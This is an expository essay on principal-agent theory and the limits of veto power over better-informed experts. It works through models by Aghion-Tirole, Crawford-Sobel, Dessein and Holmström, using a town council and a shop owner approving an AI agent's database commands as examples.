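# Formal Control over Expert Agents: Vetoes, Superior Knowledge and AI Systems

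## Principals, expert agents and the right to refuse

People who need a good decision often ask someone with more knowledge to prepare it, but keep the right to refuse. Patients do this with surgeons, ministers with civil servants, shareholders with managers, and, more recently, computer users with AI systems that carry out tasks for them. In economics and political science, the *principal* is the person or body whose interests the decision should serve and who holds the right to decide or refuse. The *agent* prepares, proposes or carries out decisions for the principal, and *delegation* is the handing over of this work. The difficulty is *information asymmetry*, which means that the agent knows something relevant to the decision that the principal does not. How useful is the right to refuse a proposal if the principal cannot judge it?

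Stephen Ross (1973), who gave one of the early definitions of agency in economics, counted as an agent anyone who acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another in some domain of decisions. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency more narrowly, as a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. An AI system is not a person and does not sign contracts, so it fits the second definition only by analogy.

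### Two approvals

A town takes its drinking water from a river. Its water engineer has drawn up a three-million-dollar treatment plan with a different disinfectant, an additive to keep the pipes from corroding, and a new filter hall. The town council must vote on it. None of the councillors has studied chemistry, and the council employs nobody who could write a rival plan. If the council votes no, the old plant keeps running.

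A shop owner sells by post and keeps her orders in a database. Some customers are listed several times under different spellings, and parcels keep going to old addresses. She cannot program, so she asks an AI agent to merge the duplicates. The agent writes commands that would change about four thousand records, and a prompt on her screen lets her approve or reject them.

An AI agent of this kind is a program built around a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the model writes the next step, often a command for another program, such as one to search files or change a table. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Many such products pause before a step that could do damage and show an *approval prompt*, which contains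 the proposed command, usually with a line or two of explanation, and a choice to allow or refuse it. The model that wrote the command generally writes the explanation too. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which they present as their own working vocabulary. In their terms, the prompt falls between decision and execution, because the agent has settled on a command but the software has not yet run it.

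The council and the shop owner each hold a *veto*. They may reject a proposal, but they lack the right or the knowledge to write another in its place. The *default* is the outcome if they refuse, which here means keeping the old plant or the untidy database. Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the decision process into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They hypothesised that organisations whose decision makers do not bear the main financial risk survive partly because the people who ratify and monitor decisions are not the ones who initiate and implement them. A veto is a right to ratify, and it gives its holder *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide or overrule. The holder may or may not also have *real authority*, effective control over what happens. The agent's *discretion* is the range of decisions that need no ratification and that the agent may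 take without being overruled. For example, the engineer adjusts doses from day to day, and the AI agent may read the order table any number of times.

An agent's *bias* is the distance between the decision he prefers and the one the principal would prefer if she knew what he knows. The term does not imply dishonesty, as it often does in everyday use. Suppose that a council that understood the engineer's measurements would choose to spend $2 million. The engineer prefers $3 million, perhaps because the town will blame him for bad water but not for the water bill. His bias is $1 million. The actual council, judging by the look of the river, might have chosen $1 million. The gap between that guess and the $2 million it would choose if it understood the measurements is due to ignorance, and even an unbiased engineer would have to persuade the council to close it. The council sees a plan $2 million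 above its own guess and cannot tell how much of the difference is justified by the measurements and how much is due to the engineer's bias.

### What the principal does not know

Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) distinguishes two ways a principal can lack information that the agent has. In *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Arrow's leading example is a patient who cannot check whether the physician has been as diligent as he could be. The principal cannot reliably infer the action from the result, because the result depends partly on chance. In *hidden information*, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, and acts on it. The principal may see the action and still "not know whether it is the most appropriate one".

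Hidden information is usually the harder of the two problems for a veto. An approval prompt addresses hidden action fairly directly by showing the command before it runs, provided that the command shown is the one that runs. But it doesn't reveal hidden information. The shop owner can read the whole command without knowing what the agent has learned from the database, for example that two customers called J. Moreau at one address are a father and a daughter. For a program, "knowing" something need only mean that the information is in what it has processed and could affect what it does.

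How badly off she is depends on the depth of her ignorance, and the models do not always distinguish the depths.

The principal's ignorance is shallowest when she could understand the proposal but has not looked at it. For example, page 40 of the engineer's plan gives the increase in the average household's bill, which any councillor could understand with half an hour's reading. Approving a proposal without looking at it, or without any independent judgement of it, is *rubber-stamping*.

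At a deeper level, the principal could understand the matter, but only by spending money or time. The council could pay a consultant to take it through the corrosion tests, or adjourn for two months to study them. Harris and Raviv (1979) noted that early models of agency tended to assume either that everybody knows the agent's action or that only the agent does. They credited Robert Townsend with an intermediate case, in which one party can obtain the other's exact information by paying for it. A principal in that position faces an ordinary decision about whether the inquiry is worth the money or time.

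At the greatest depth, disclosure does not help the shop owner, because she could not judge the work even if the agent showed her everything. She could spend a whole afternoon with the full commands and the full table and still not know whether the merge will attach an unpaid invoice to the wrong person.

With enough effort she could overcome this last condition too, by spending two years learning to program, so the boundary between it and the previous one depends on the time available and the stakes. But her answer is due today, and for this decision, learning that would take longer than that is as good as impossible. Hiring a second expert does not quite remove the distinction either, because she would then have two opinions she cannot check instead of one. That may be a great improvement, but she still would not understand the question herself.

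The same distinction separates *hard information*, which the principal can verify once she has it, from *soft information*, which she cannot. Whether information is hard or soft depends on who receives it. A laboratory reading of lead in tap water, with the sample kept for retesting, is hard for nearly anyone who can order a retest. The engineer's judgment about how forty-year-old pipes will react to a new disinfectant is soft for the council and perhaps for other engineers too. The same database command is hard information to a programmer and soft to the shop owner.

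Economists have studied the deepest gap in knowledge between principal and expert mostly through markets for repairs and medicine. A *credence good* is a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the term to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added it to an older classification of goods in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's own definition stresses that the expert knows better than the customer what quality the customer needs. If a mechanic replaces the engine of a car that needs only an adjustment, the car runs and the owner notices no difference. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, also describe a second usage, which covers goods whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as food that may or may not be organic. The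 council's problem has elements of both, because it does not know what treatment the river needs and will have trouble finding out what treatment the river got.

According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, a seller may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the case calls for (overtreatment), or do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). Which of these tempts the seller depends on what the customer can verify. Suppose a garage is paid only if the car runs afterwards. If the customer cannot observe the repair, the garage gains most by making a cheap repair and charging for an expensive one, since it can bill for unneeded work without spending money to do it. If the customer asks for the old part back, the garage can no longer overcharge, but it has reason to do unnecessary big jobs if they carry a better margin. The customer can tell from the old part that the garage replaced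 it, but not whether the repair was needed, unless he can also recognize a worn part. A log of everything an AI agent did to the order database has the same limitation for an owner who cannot read it critically.

### The master as amateur

The classic statement of the problem is about governments. In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that the political master, facing the trained official, always finds himself "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". Weber described bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model against which to compare real administrations. His widow Marianne published the account in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*).

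The passage is relevant to vetoes because Weber held that its claim is true whatever formal powers the master has. His list of masters includes a people that can call referendums and remove officials, a parliament that can vote a government out, an aristocratic council, an elected president and a hereditary king. He thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest master, because such a monarch depends on officials alone for information, while a constitutional king at least hears public criticism of their work. Officials also deliberately widen the gap in knowledge by keeping what they know and intend secret well beyond what diplomacy or defence requires, and by resisting a parliament's attempts to investigate. Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great, whose decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

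These are a historian's illustrations, with no measurement behind them, and Weber's conclusion was more careful than people who quote the one sentence tend to suggest. He left open whether the power of officials was growing in modern states. He argued that being indispensable does not make anyone powerful, since otherwise slaves would have ruled every economy that ran on their labour. A monarch with many ambitious candidates for office can easily replace an uncooperative official. The administration will also work for whoever gains control of it, so an occupying enemy need replace only the top officials. This seems at odds with the story about Frederick, whose officials disobeyed him. But disobedience is a separate problem from a ruler's lack of knowledge, because officials can obey every order while the person at the top has little idea which orders to give.

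### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling assumed that principal and agent each pursue their own interests and so will sometimes diverge. They divided the resulting *agency costs* into three parts. *Monitoring* is what the principal spends to limit the agent's divergence, including through observation, budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. A requirement to seek approval belongs here. *Bonding* is what the agent spends to guarantee that he will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. The *residual loss* is the harm to the principal from the divergence that remains after both have spent sensibly.

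Some invented figures for the council show how the parts trade off. Assume that the extra million in the engineer's plan buys nothing the town values. With no checks, the residual loss is $1 million. Now the council pays $40,000 for an outside review, the engineer takes out $10,000 of liability insurance, and the plan comes down to $2.3 million. Agency costs are

$$40{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 300{,}000 = 350{,}000.$$

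It is not worth commissioning a further study for $100,000 if it would trim the plan by only another $60,000. Some loss therefore remains even under the best arrangement, and this loss is not proof that anyone was careless.

This is hard to apply when the principal cannot judge the work. She knows what monitoring costs, but she cannot measure the residual loss because she does not know which decision would have served her best. The council in the example knows about the $40,000 it spends on monitoring but cannot work out the $300,000 loss, so it cannot calculate how much checking to buy.

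### The argument for control

A simple and rather persuasive objection to Weber's picture is that, whatever the expert knows, nothing happens until the principal agrees. The full argument requires four premises.

1. The decisions that matter reach the principal.
2. She can tell good proposals from bad.
3. Refusing does not leave her worse off than approving.
4. The agent obeys a refusal.

Therefore a principal with a veto is in control.

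"Control" here means that no bad proposal on an important matter takes effect without the principal's consent, or with consent she gave by mistake. It does not guarantee her the best possible plan, since she cannot write one.

The first premise is about which decisions come up for approval. The council votes on the plan but never on Tuesday's dose, and the software prompts the shop owner only for the kinds of action someone has configured it to flag. The second premise requires only that the principal have a reliable way to tell which proposals to accept and which to reject, even if she couldn't write or understand them herself.

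The third premise concerns only bad plans, since refusing a good one naturally leaves the principal worse off. "Bad" has to mean worse than what an agent who shared her aims would have proposed, because if it meant worse than the default, the premise would be true by definition. The $3 million plan is bad because a $2 million plan would have been enough, but the council may still prefer it to keeping the old plant for another ten years.

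The fourth covers more than open defiance of the kind Frederick met. An agent obeys a refusal if the rejected thing does not happen, so it disobeys if it reaches the same result by a route that needs no approval.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. A council of chemists could see what was wrong with the plan and still have to pass it, if the engineer had let the old plant fall apart before the vote. A shop owner with a perfect backup loses nothing by refusing, but may still click "allow" on the wrong command.

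## Formal authority and real authority

For most principals, the second premise of the argument for control holds only some of the time. A councillor, for example, may or may not have had time to work through the corrosion tests before the vote. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic model of this situation. Following Weber, it makes real authority depend on who knows what. The principal in the model has more than a veto, because when she overrules the agent she can replace his project with one of her own choosing. The value of that power depends on how often she knows enough to use it.

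### How the model works

A principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. There are at least three possible projects, which at first look alike to both parties. Doing nothing gives each party zero. The principal's favorite project would bring her a profit of $B$. The agent's favorite would bring him a private benefit of $b$, which may be a better career, useful experience or less work.

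The principal gets $\alpha B$ on average when the agent's favourite project goes ahead, and the agent gets $\beta b$ on average when the principal's favourite does. Aghion and Tirole call $\alpha$ and $\beta$ *congruence parameters*. They lie between 0 and 1, and an $\alpha$ close to 1 means the agent has little bias. In the simplest version, only one project is worth anything to the principal and only one to the agent, and $\alpha$ is the probability that they are the same project. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the engineer's favourite plan has a 60% chance of being the council's best plan and a 40% chance of being harmless but worthless to the council.

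Both parties then investigate. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent has probability $e$ of learning the same. A higher probability takes more effort, which costs the principal $g(E)$, and this cost rises ever more steeply as $E$ approaches 1. The agent has a similar cost function. If he has learned anything, he recommends a project, and the principal decides.

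An informed principal picks her own favourite project, whatever the agent recommended. An uninformed principal has three options. She could pick a project herself, but some projects are so bad that a random choice would lose money on average. She could refuse the agent's proposal and get zero. Or she could approve it and get $\alpha B$ on average, which is more than zero. Rubber-stamping is therefore her best choice, even if she is perfectly conscientious. The agent has real authority in these cases, although she could legally overrule him.

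Her expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The first term covers cases in which the principal is informed and gets her favourite option. The second covers cases in which only the agent is informed and she approves what he wants. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

Each party investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g'(E) \quad \text{for the principal,}$$

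$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e) \quad \text{for the agent.}$$

The principal gets $B$ if she becomes informed and can expect $\alpha e B$ if she relies on the agent, so she checks less if he is diligent and shares her aims. His knowledge matters only when she is uninformed, which happens with probability $1-E$, so the more she checks, the less reason he has to find anything out.

### Why costlier checking can help her

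Suppose that $B = b = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Checking costs the principal $cE^2/2$, and investigating costs the agent $e^2/2$. The two conditions become $1 - 0.6e = cE$ and $1 - E = e$, so $E = 0.4/(c-0.6)$. The table compares a principal whose checking cost is fairly low with one whose cost is twice as high.

| | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the principal is informed ($E$) | 0.29 | 0.12 |
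| Probability that the agent is informed ($e$) | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cases decided by the agent's proposal | 51% | 78% |
| Cases in which nothing happens | 20% | 10% |
| Principal's net payoff | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The second principal has less control over what happens but is better off. Because she interferes less, the agent has more reason to investigate and comes up with a proposal more often. If he had investigated only as much as before, with $e$ at 0.71, the higher cost would have cut her payoff to 0.47. His extra work makes up for nearly all of what she loses by making fewer choices herself, and she spends much less on checking.

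This result holds only if the agent is fairly trustworthy. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same rise in the cost of checking lowers her payoff from 0.31 to 0.25, and she breaks even at about $\alpha = 0.4$. The result also requires the agent to work harder when he has more influence, which is doubtful for software.

The principal could go further and hand over the formal right itself. In the example with $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent would then investigate until he was certain, and she would get 0.60, more than in either column of the table. This extreme result depends on the quadratic costs, which make certainty worth reaching, whereas Aghion and Tirole assume that it never is. But in general, giving up the right encourages the agent's initiative and reduces the principal's control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she is more likely to give it up when a decision matters little to her and a lot to the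 agent, when she can trust him, and when the matter is too new for her to have experience with it.

More checking makes an agent behave better when both sides know in advance which action is wrong. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of embezzlement, tax evasion and a borrower's pretence that he cannot pay. They contrast these cases with their own model, in which nobody knows at the outset which project is best and the agent has to be willing to look for it. Auditing the engineer's expenses gives him more reason to be honest about them, but if the council redesigns his filter hall every time, he has less reason to work on the design.

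### What gives the agent more say

Several things can raise the agent's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right, and the simplest is overload. Suppose the principal with $c = 2$ takes on a second agent with a separate task, and her cost depends on her total checking. Each extra bit of checking now costs her twice as much, and the figures in the right-hand column apply to each agent. She is informed about 12% of each agent's projects, down from 29%.

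Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is always optimal in their model. A superior is overloaded when one more subordinate would reduce the firm's profit if everybody's behaviour stayed the same. She accepts this because subordinates who know she is busy believe she will leave them alone. A footnote adds that she would rather promise to take her afternoons off, but nobody would believe her.

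Urgency has a similar effect. Here the principal starts checking only after the agent has made his proposal, and every day of checking delays the project. Suppose she has a 5% chance of learning the truth on the first day and a smaller chance on each later one, $\alpha$ is again 0.6, and future profits count as much as present ones. A day's delay costs her 0.6 of a day's profit, which is what she could expect from approving now. It also gives her a 5% chance of adding 0.4 of a day's profit on each of the project's remaining $T$ days. The expected gain is $0.05 \times 0.4 \times T = 0.02T$, which exceeds 0.6 only if $T$ is more than 30. She therefore approves any shorter project without checking it. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved, and outside examiners who wait for the thesis, by which time they usually have to accept what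 they are given.

Adding superiors can increase or reduce an agent's real authority. If two equal partners share the profit, each has less reason to check and can hope that the other will do it. In the example with $c = 2$, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 29% to 22%, and the agent decides 61% of cases, up from 51%. But this result depends on how quickly checking gets harder. If each superior can check a little without effort but cannot check any more than that, adding superiors increases the total amount of checking. The effect is harder to predict when superiors want different things. One of them may be more inclined to use a veto, and each has a reason to learn the facts for herself, but an agent may also be able to play them off against one another.

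Good measures of performance also increase the agent's real authority. If the principal can pay him for profitable projects, he has more reason to find them and she has less reason to check his choice. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler, who observed that General Electric ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses in the 1980s. But its head office was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

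### Promises not to overrule

A superior can also let a subordinate have his way when she knows that her own choice would be better. If she deals with many subordinates over the years, she may want a reputation for intervening only in important matters, because she loses more from discouraging subordinates than she gains by winning small disagreements. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, in which the superior defers because she is uninformed.

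In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that delegation within an organisation is a promise that no court will enforce. They assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Delegation therefore lasts only as long as the boss has more to gain from keeping her word than from breaking it.

The earlier figures indicate roughly how patient the principal must be. With $c = 2$, she gets 0.60 per decision if the agent believes she will never overrule him and 0.51 if he does not. Suppose she learns that her own favourite would bring her 1 and that his proposal would bring her nothing. Overruling him gains her 1 today, but if nobody trusts her afterwards, she loses 0.09 on every later decision. Keeping the promise is worthwhile only if each decision matters to her at least 92% as much as the one before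 it. If ten times as much is at stake today and later decisions are of the usual size, this threshold rises to 99%. A promise of this kind is therefore least reliable for the largest decisions.

Baker and colleagues added that the boss's information affects her temptation to break the promise, as well as the quality of the decision. If she cannot see that a proposal is bad for her, she has no particular reason to overrule it, so having less information helps her keep the promise.

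A principal can also make it harder for herself to intervene. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the agent may start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She will then stop it only if letting it continue would cause her a large loss. Their political example is a president, who can make many decisions alone but whose authority the legislature can remove by impeachment.

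### Why a subordinate may keep quiet

So far the agent has chosen only how hard to investigate. He may also know something from the start that would make it easier for the principal to check the projects, such as which few are worth a look. If she becomes informed, he gets $\beta b$ from her favourite project. If she remains uninformed, he gets $eb$, because with probability $e$ he finds his own favourite and she approves it. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that he will share what he knows only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$.

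Suppose the agent's information would halve the principal's cost of checking, from $c = 4$ to $c = 2$, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.6. Telling her would lower his payoff from 0.46 to 0.43, so he keeps quiet. She is better off as a result because, as we saw, she does better with the higher cost. If both parameters are 0.2, telling her would raise her payoff from 0.25 to 0.31 but lower his from 0.35 to 0.24. In this example, the agent has a stronger reason to withhold the information when the principal would benefit from it.

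An agent who holds the formal right to decide doesn't have to worry that the principal will use what he tells her to overrule him, and she may come up with a good idea when he has none. A council may therefore learn less from its engineer because it has the last word. But if the two sides' aims are close enough, the agent may communicate more as a subordinate than he would if he decided alone. The next section covers how much an expert's unverifiable advice can convey.

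### When some proposals are harmful

The result that an uninformed principal always approves depends on the basic model's assumption that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Under that assumption, a principal who could veto projects but not substitute her own would gain nothing by using the veto, even if she were fully informed.

Many real proposals can do damage. A new disinfectant, for example, may draw lead out of old pipes. To see what changes, suppose that the agent's favourite is worth 1 to the principal with probability 0.6, is worth nothing with probability 0.2, and does harm worth −2 with probability 0.2. If she cannot verify anything the agent tells her, approving is worth

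$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.2,$$

so she still approves, and one proposal in five harms her. If the harm is −4, the average falls to −0.2. Now she refuses everything, including the 60% of proposals that would have served her perfectly. In both cases she has the right to refuse and no way of using it selectively.

Aghion and Tirole show in footnote 8 that, when information is hard, the principal can refuse any proposal unless the agent shows her evidence that it is not the harmful kind. An agent whose favourite project is harmful must then propose another or get none. In the example, her average payoff is at least 0.6 however bad the harmful project is, provided that his alternative does not hurt her. Her formal right regains some force even though she has learned nothing about the projects by her own efforts.

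It regains only some, because the agent still chooses among the harmless projects and may pick one worth nothing to the principal over one worth 1. In the argument for control, that choice would still count as a bad proposal. The method also works only if the principal can verify the evidence she receives. If the shop owner demands proof that the merge is safe and gets a page of database commands, she must again accept everything or refuse everything.

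### A laboratory test

Real authority is hard to measure in actual organisations. Aghion and Tirole note that counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates can mislead, because subordinates do not propose what they expect their superiors to reject. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what each party wants. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game and had volunteers play it, mainly students in Zurich. There were 504 participants, including those in control treatments.

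Each pair of players, a principal and an agent, was shown 36 cards, one face up and 35 face down. The face-up card paid both players 10 points. One face-down card was the principal's favourite, another was the agent's favourite, and the rest paid nothing. A player's own favourite paid 40 points, and the other player's favourite paid 20 or 35, depending on the treatment. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent. Both players then bought a probability of seeing all the cards, at a cost of 25 points for certainty and 6.25 points for a 50% chance. The player without the right to choose recommended a card but could not prove what it was, and the other player then chose. They played ten rounds with changing partners.

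Principals who had kept the right to decide and seen the cards chose their own favourite every time. Those who had not seen the cards followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases. This is good evidence that people rubber-stamp recommendations when they benefit from doing so. An informed agent's favourite was worth at least 20 points to the principal, compared with 10 for the safe card and an average of less than 3 for a random guess. No card could hurt the principal, so the experiment does not show how readily people approve proposals that might do damage.

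The evidence for the link between checking and initiative is weaker. According to the theory, a subordinate who expects the principal to check 10 percentage points less should raise his own effort by 6 points. The agents in the experiment raised theirs by only 1.6. Depending on the treatment, agents made no effort in 28% to 50% of their choices as subordinates, although a small effort cost almost nothing. If the agent in the earlier numerical example responded as weakly relative to the prediction, doubling the cost of checking would lower the principal's payoff from 0.51 to 0.49 instead of raising it to 0.56. The formal right had a much larger effect. In the treatment where each player's favourite paid the other 20 points, agents averaged an effort of 14 without the right and 68 with it.

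Fehr and colleagues were most interested in principals' reluctance to give up the right. In the two treatments in which the agent's favourite paid the principal 35 points, a principal interested only in her earnings should always have given the right away, but principals did so in only 35.5% and 42.7% of cases. The prediction that they would always delegate is rather fragile in the first treatment, where the expected gain was only 0.7 points on a payoff of 23.3. But principals who delegated actually earned 30% more than those who did not in the first treatment and 45% more in the second. Ignorance of the agents' likely effort does not explain the reluctance, because 68% and 92% of the decisions to keep the right were likely to lose the principals money by their own stated expectations.

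This seems to be partly because people dislike being overruled. Principals who had delegated, found their favourite card and then seen the agent pick his own were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had found nothing, although both had been paid the same. In another treatment, the player without the right to decide could neither investigate nor recommend, so nobody could be overruled. Principals then delegated 67.1% of the time, against 41.3% in a comparison treatment of equal length. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to fear of regret. Whatever the cause, how much people want to keep the right to decide is a poor guide to whether having it helps.

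Later work supports the broad finding. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*) designed a separate experiment to measure what a decision right is worth to people beyond the money it brings, and found that the large majority valued it for its own sake. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023, *The intrinsic value of decision rights*) repeated that experiment with very similar results and found no overall difference between individuals and teams.

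*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 laboratory studies, including *The Lure of Authority*, with larger samples where the original size would have been too small for a reliable test. Eleven of the 18 gave a significant result in the original direction, and the average effect was 66% of the original size. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study among the successes. Camerer and colleagues tested only the result they considered most important in each study, so the successful replication does not extend to every finding about effort and regret.

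## Taking advice, delegating and limiting discretion

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can learn the truth by working at it, but in practice she often can't, at least not before the decision is due. She can then decide alone with what little she knows, consult the agent before deciding, delegate the decision, or delegate it within limits. Economists have compared these four options in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

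The right decision for the principal is a number between 0 and 1, called the *state*, and every value is equally likely. Only the agent knows the state, and he wants the decision to exceed it by a fixed amount $b$, his bias. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and the one they want, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The agent cannot prove anything he tells the principal, but she knows the size of his bias.

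In the town council example, suppose the river could need any amount of spending from zero to $10 million, and the council has no idea how much. The engineer's bias of $1 million is then $b = 0.1$. A council that decides alone should spend $5 million, the middle of the range. Its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of $2.9 million.

### Advice in coarse categories

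If the council believed the engineer's figure, he would say $3 million when the river needed $2 million. If it subtracted $1 million from whatever he said, he would say $4 million. He has a reason to offset any correction the council makes for his bias, so the council cannot believe any exact figure he gives.

The decision-maker can believe a vaguer report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the state lies in. Economists call such costless, unverifiable messages *cheap talk*. The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a correct proof.

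With two ranges, "low" and "high", let $x$ be the boundary. A principal who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of the low range, $x/2$. If she hears "high", she chooses $(1+x)/2$. The agent must have no reason to misuse either word, so at the boundary he must be indifferent between them. His favourite decision there, $x+b$, therefore lies halfway between her two choices:

$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

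With $b = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.3. If the river needs less than $3 million, the engineer says "low" and the council spends $1.5 million. Otherwise he says "high" and the council spends $6.5 million. When the river needs $2 million, he wants the council to spend $3 million, but he can't exaggerate slightly with only two words available. He says "low" because $1.5 million is closer to $3 million than $6.5 million is. The council's average loss falls to 0.031.

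More ranges are possible if the bias is smaller. Each range must be wider than the one below it by $4b$, because an agent who wants more is always tempted to claim the next range up. $N$ ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if $2N(N-1)b$ is less than 1, and the principal's loss is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is the loss from dividing the scale into only $N$ parts, and the second is the loss from those parts being unequal. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the agent's advice conveys no information. These figures describe the most informative equilibrium. There is always another in which she ignores him, so he has no reason to say anything useful.

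The agent suffers from this too. At $b = 0.1$ his average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the principal knew the state and chose her preferred action. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, point out how badly this fits Weber's picture of the expert towering over the dilettante. In this model, the expert would gladly share his knowledge if the principal could believe him.

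### Handing over the decision

An agent free to decide chooses the state plus $b$, so the principal's loss is always $b^2$. At $b = 0.1$ this is 0.010, about a third of her loss when she takes advice and keeps the decision. The council overspends by $1 million every time, but it no longer spends $6.5 million on a river that needs $3.5 million.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, turned this comparison into a general result. A principal prefers handing the decision to a better-informed agent over asking for his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the present model, the loss from advice minus the loss from delegation is

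$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-4)}{3},$$

which is positive for any $N$ of 2 or more. Delegation is therefore better whenever advice conveys anything at all. Delegation also beats deciding alone until $b^2$ reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the principal would learn nothing from the agent's advice and should still let him decide.

This result means that the principal does worse by taking advice than by delegating. If she keeps the decision, she makes no systematic error, because she corrects for the agent's bias on average. But the agent protects himself from her correction by being vague, and the vagueness harms her more than the bias would have if she had delegated.

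### Setting a ceiling

She need not choose between full control and none. Bengt Holmström, who introduced the problem in 1977 and whose *On the Theory of Delegation* is one of its standard references, asked which set of decisions a principal should allow an informed agent to choose from. If the agent always wants more, the natural limit is a ceiling $c$. He chooses what he likes up to $c$, and takes $c$ itself when he would prefer something higher. That happens in every state above $c-b$. The principal's loss is

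$$b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3}{3} + \frac{(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

A small increase in the ceiling changes the loss by $b^2-(1-c)^2$ per unit. This rate is zero at $c = 1-b$, which gives the lowest loss, $b^2 - 4b^3/3$.

The answer is $c = 1-b$ because the principal would choose that same level if she knew only that the agent had hit the ceiling. The ceiling binds in all states from $1-2b$ to 1, and the middle of that range is $1-b$. For the council, the ceiling is $9 million, and the engineer still gets his way in 80% of cases.

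The table gives the principal's average loss under all four arrangements.

| | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.25$ | $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hear advice, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.160 |
| Delegate with the best ceiling | 0.0087 | 0.042 | 0.075 |

When the agent's bias is small, most of the gain comes from letting him decide, and the ceiling adds little. At a bias of 0.4 the ceiling matters a great deal, because full delegation would be nearly twice as bad for the principal as acting on her own best guess. The ceiling is then 0.6, and the agent gets his preferred action only 20% of the time, but the principal still does a little better than she would alone. At a bias of 0.5 the ceiling falls to 0.5, which is her own best guess, and the agent's knowledge becomes useless to her.

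*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) explains why forbidding some decisions in the middle as well would make both parties worse off. An agent who cannot have his favourite takes the nearest allowed decision, sometimes lower and sometimes higher. Across the gap, the average decision stays the same, but decisions vary more around what either party wants. The two-word advice in the council's case leaves a large gap, since the engineer can obtain only $1.5 million or $6.5 million. Allowing everything between those two figures would cut the council's loss from 0.031 to 0.020. Replacing the limits with a single ceiling of $9 million would cut it to 0.0087.

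To set the ceiling, the council needs to know how far its engineer's wishes differ from its own and what range of spending is plausible, but it doesn't need to know anything about corrosion or disinfectants. Such a limit therefore gives a principal some protection even when she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. As the next section explains, a veto can have the same effect as a ceiling under some conditions.

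### When the conflict is large

When the agent's bias exceeds 0.29, a principal who can't limit the agent's discretion does better by deciding alone than by delegating fully. Two other arrangements may still let the principal benefit from the agent's knowledge.

Dessein identified cases in which the principal is better off giving the decision to an intermediary, who hears the agent's advice first, than deciding herself or letting the agent decide. Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.3 and the intermediary, a manager, has a bias of 0.15. The manager's preferences are close enough to the agent's for the agent to advise him with one of two messages, and close enough to the principal's that he won't misuse the advice badly. The principal's loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.090 if the agent decides. She would still prefer to let the agent decide subject to a ceiling,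 which would reduce her loss to 0.054.

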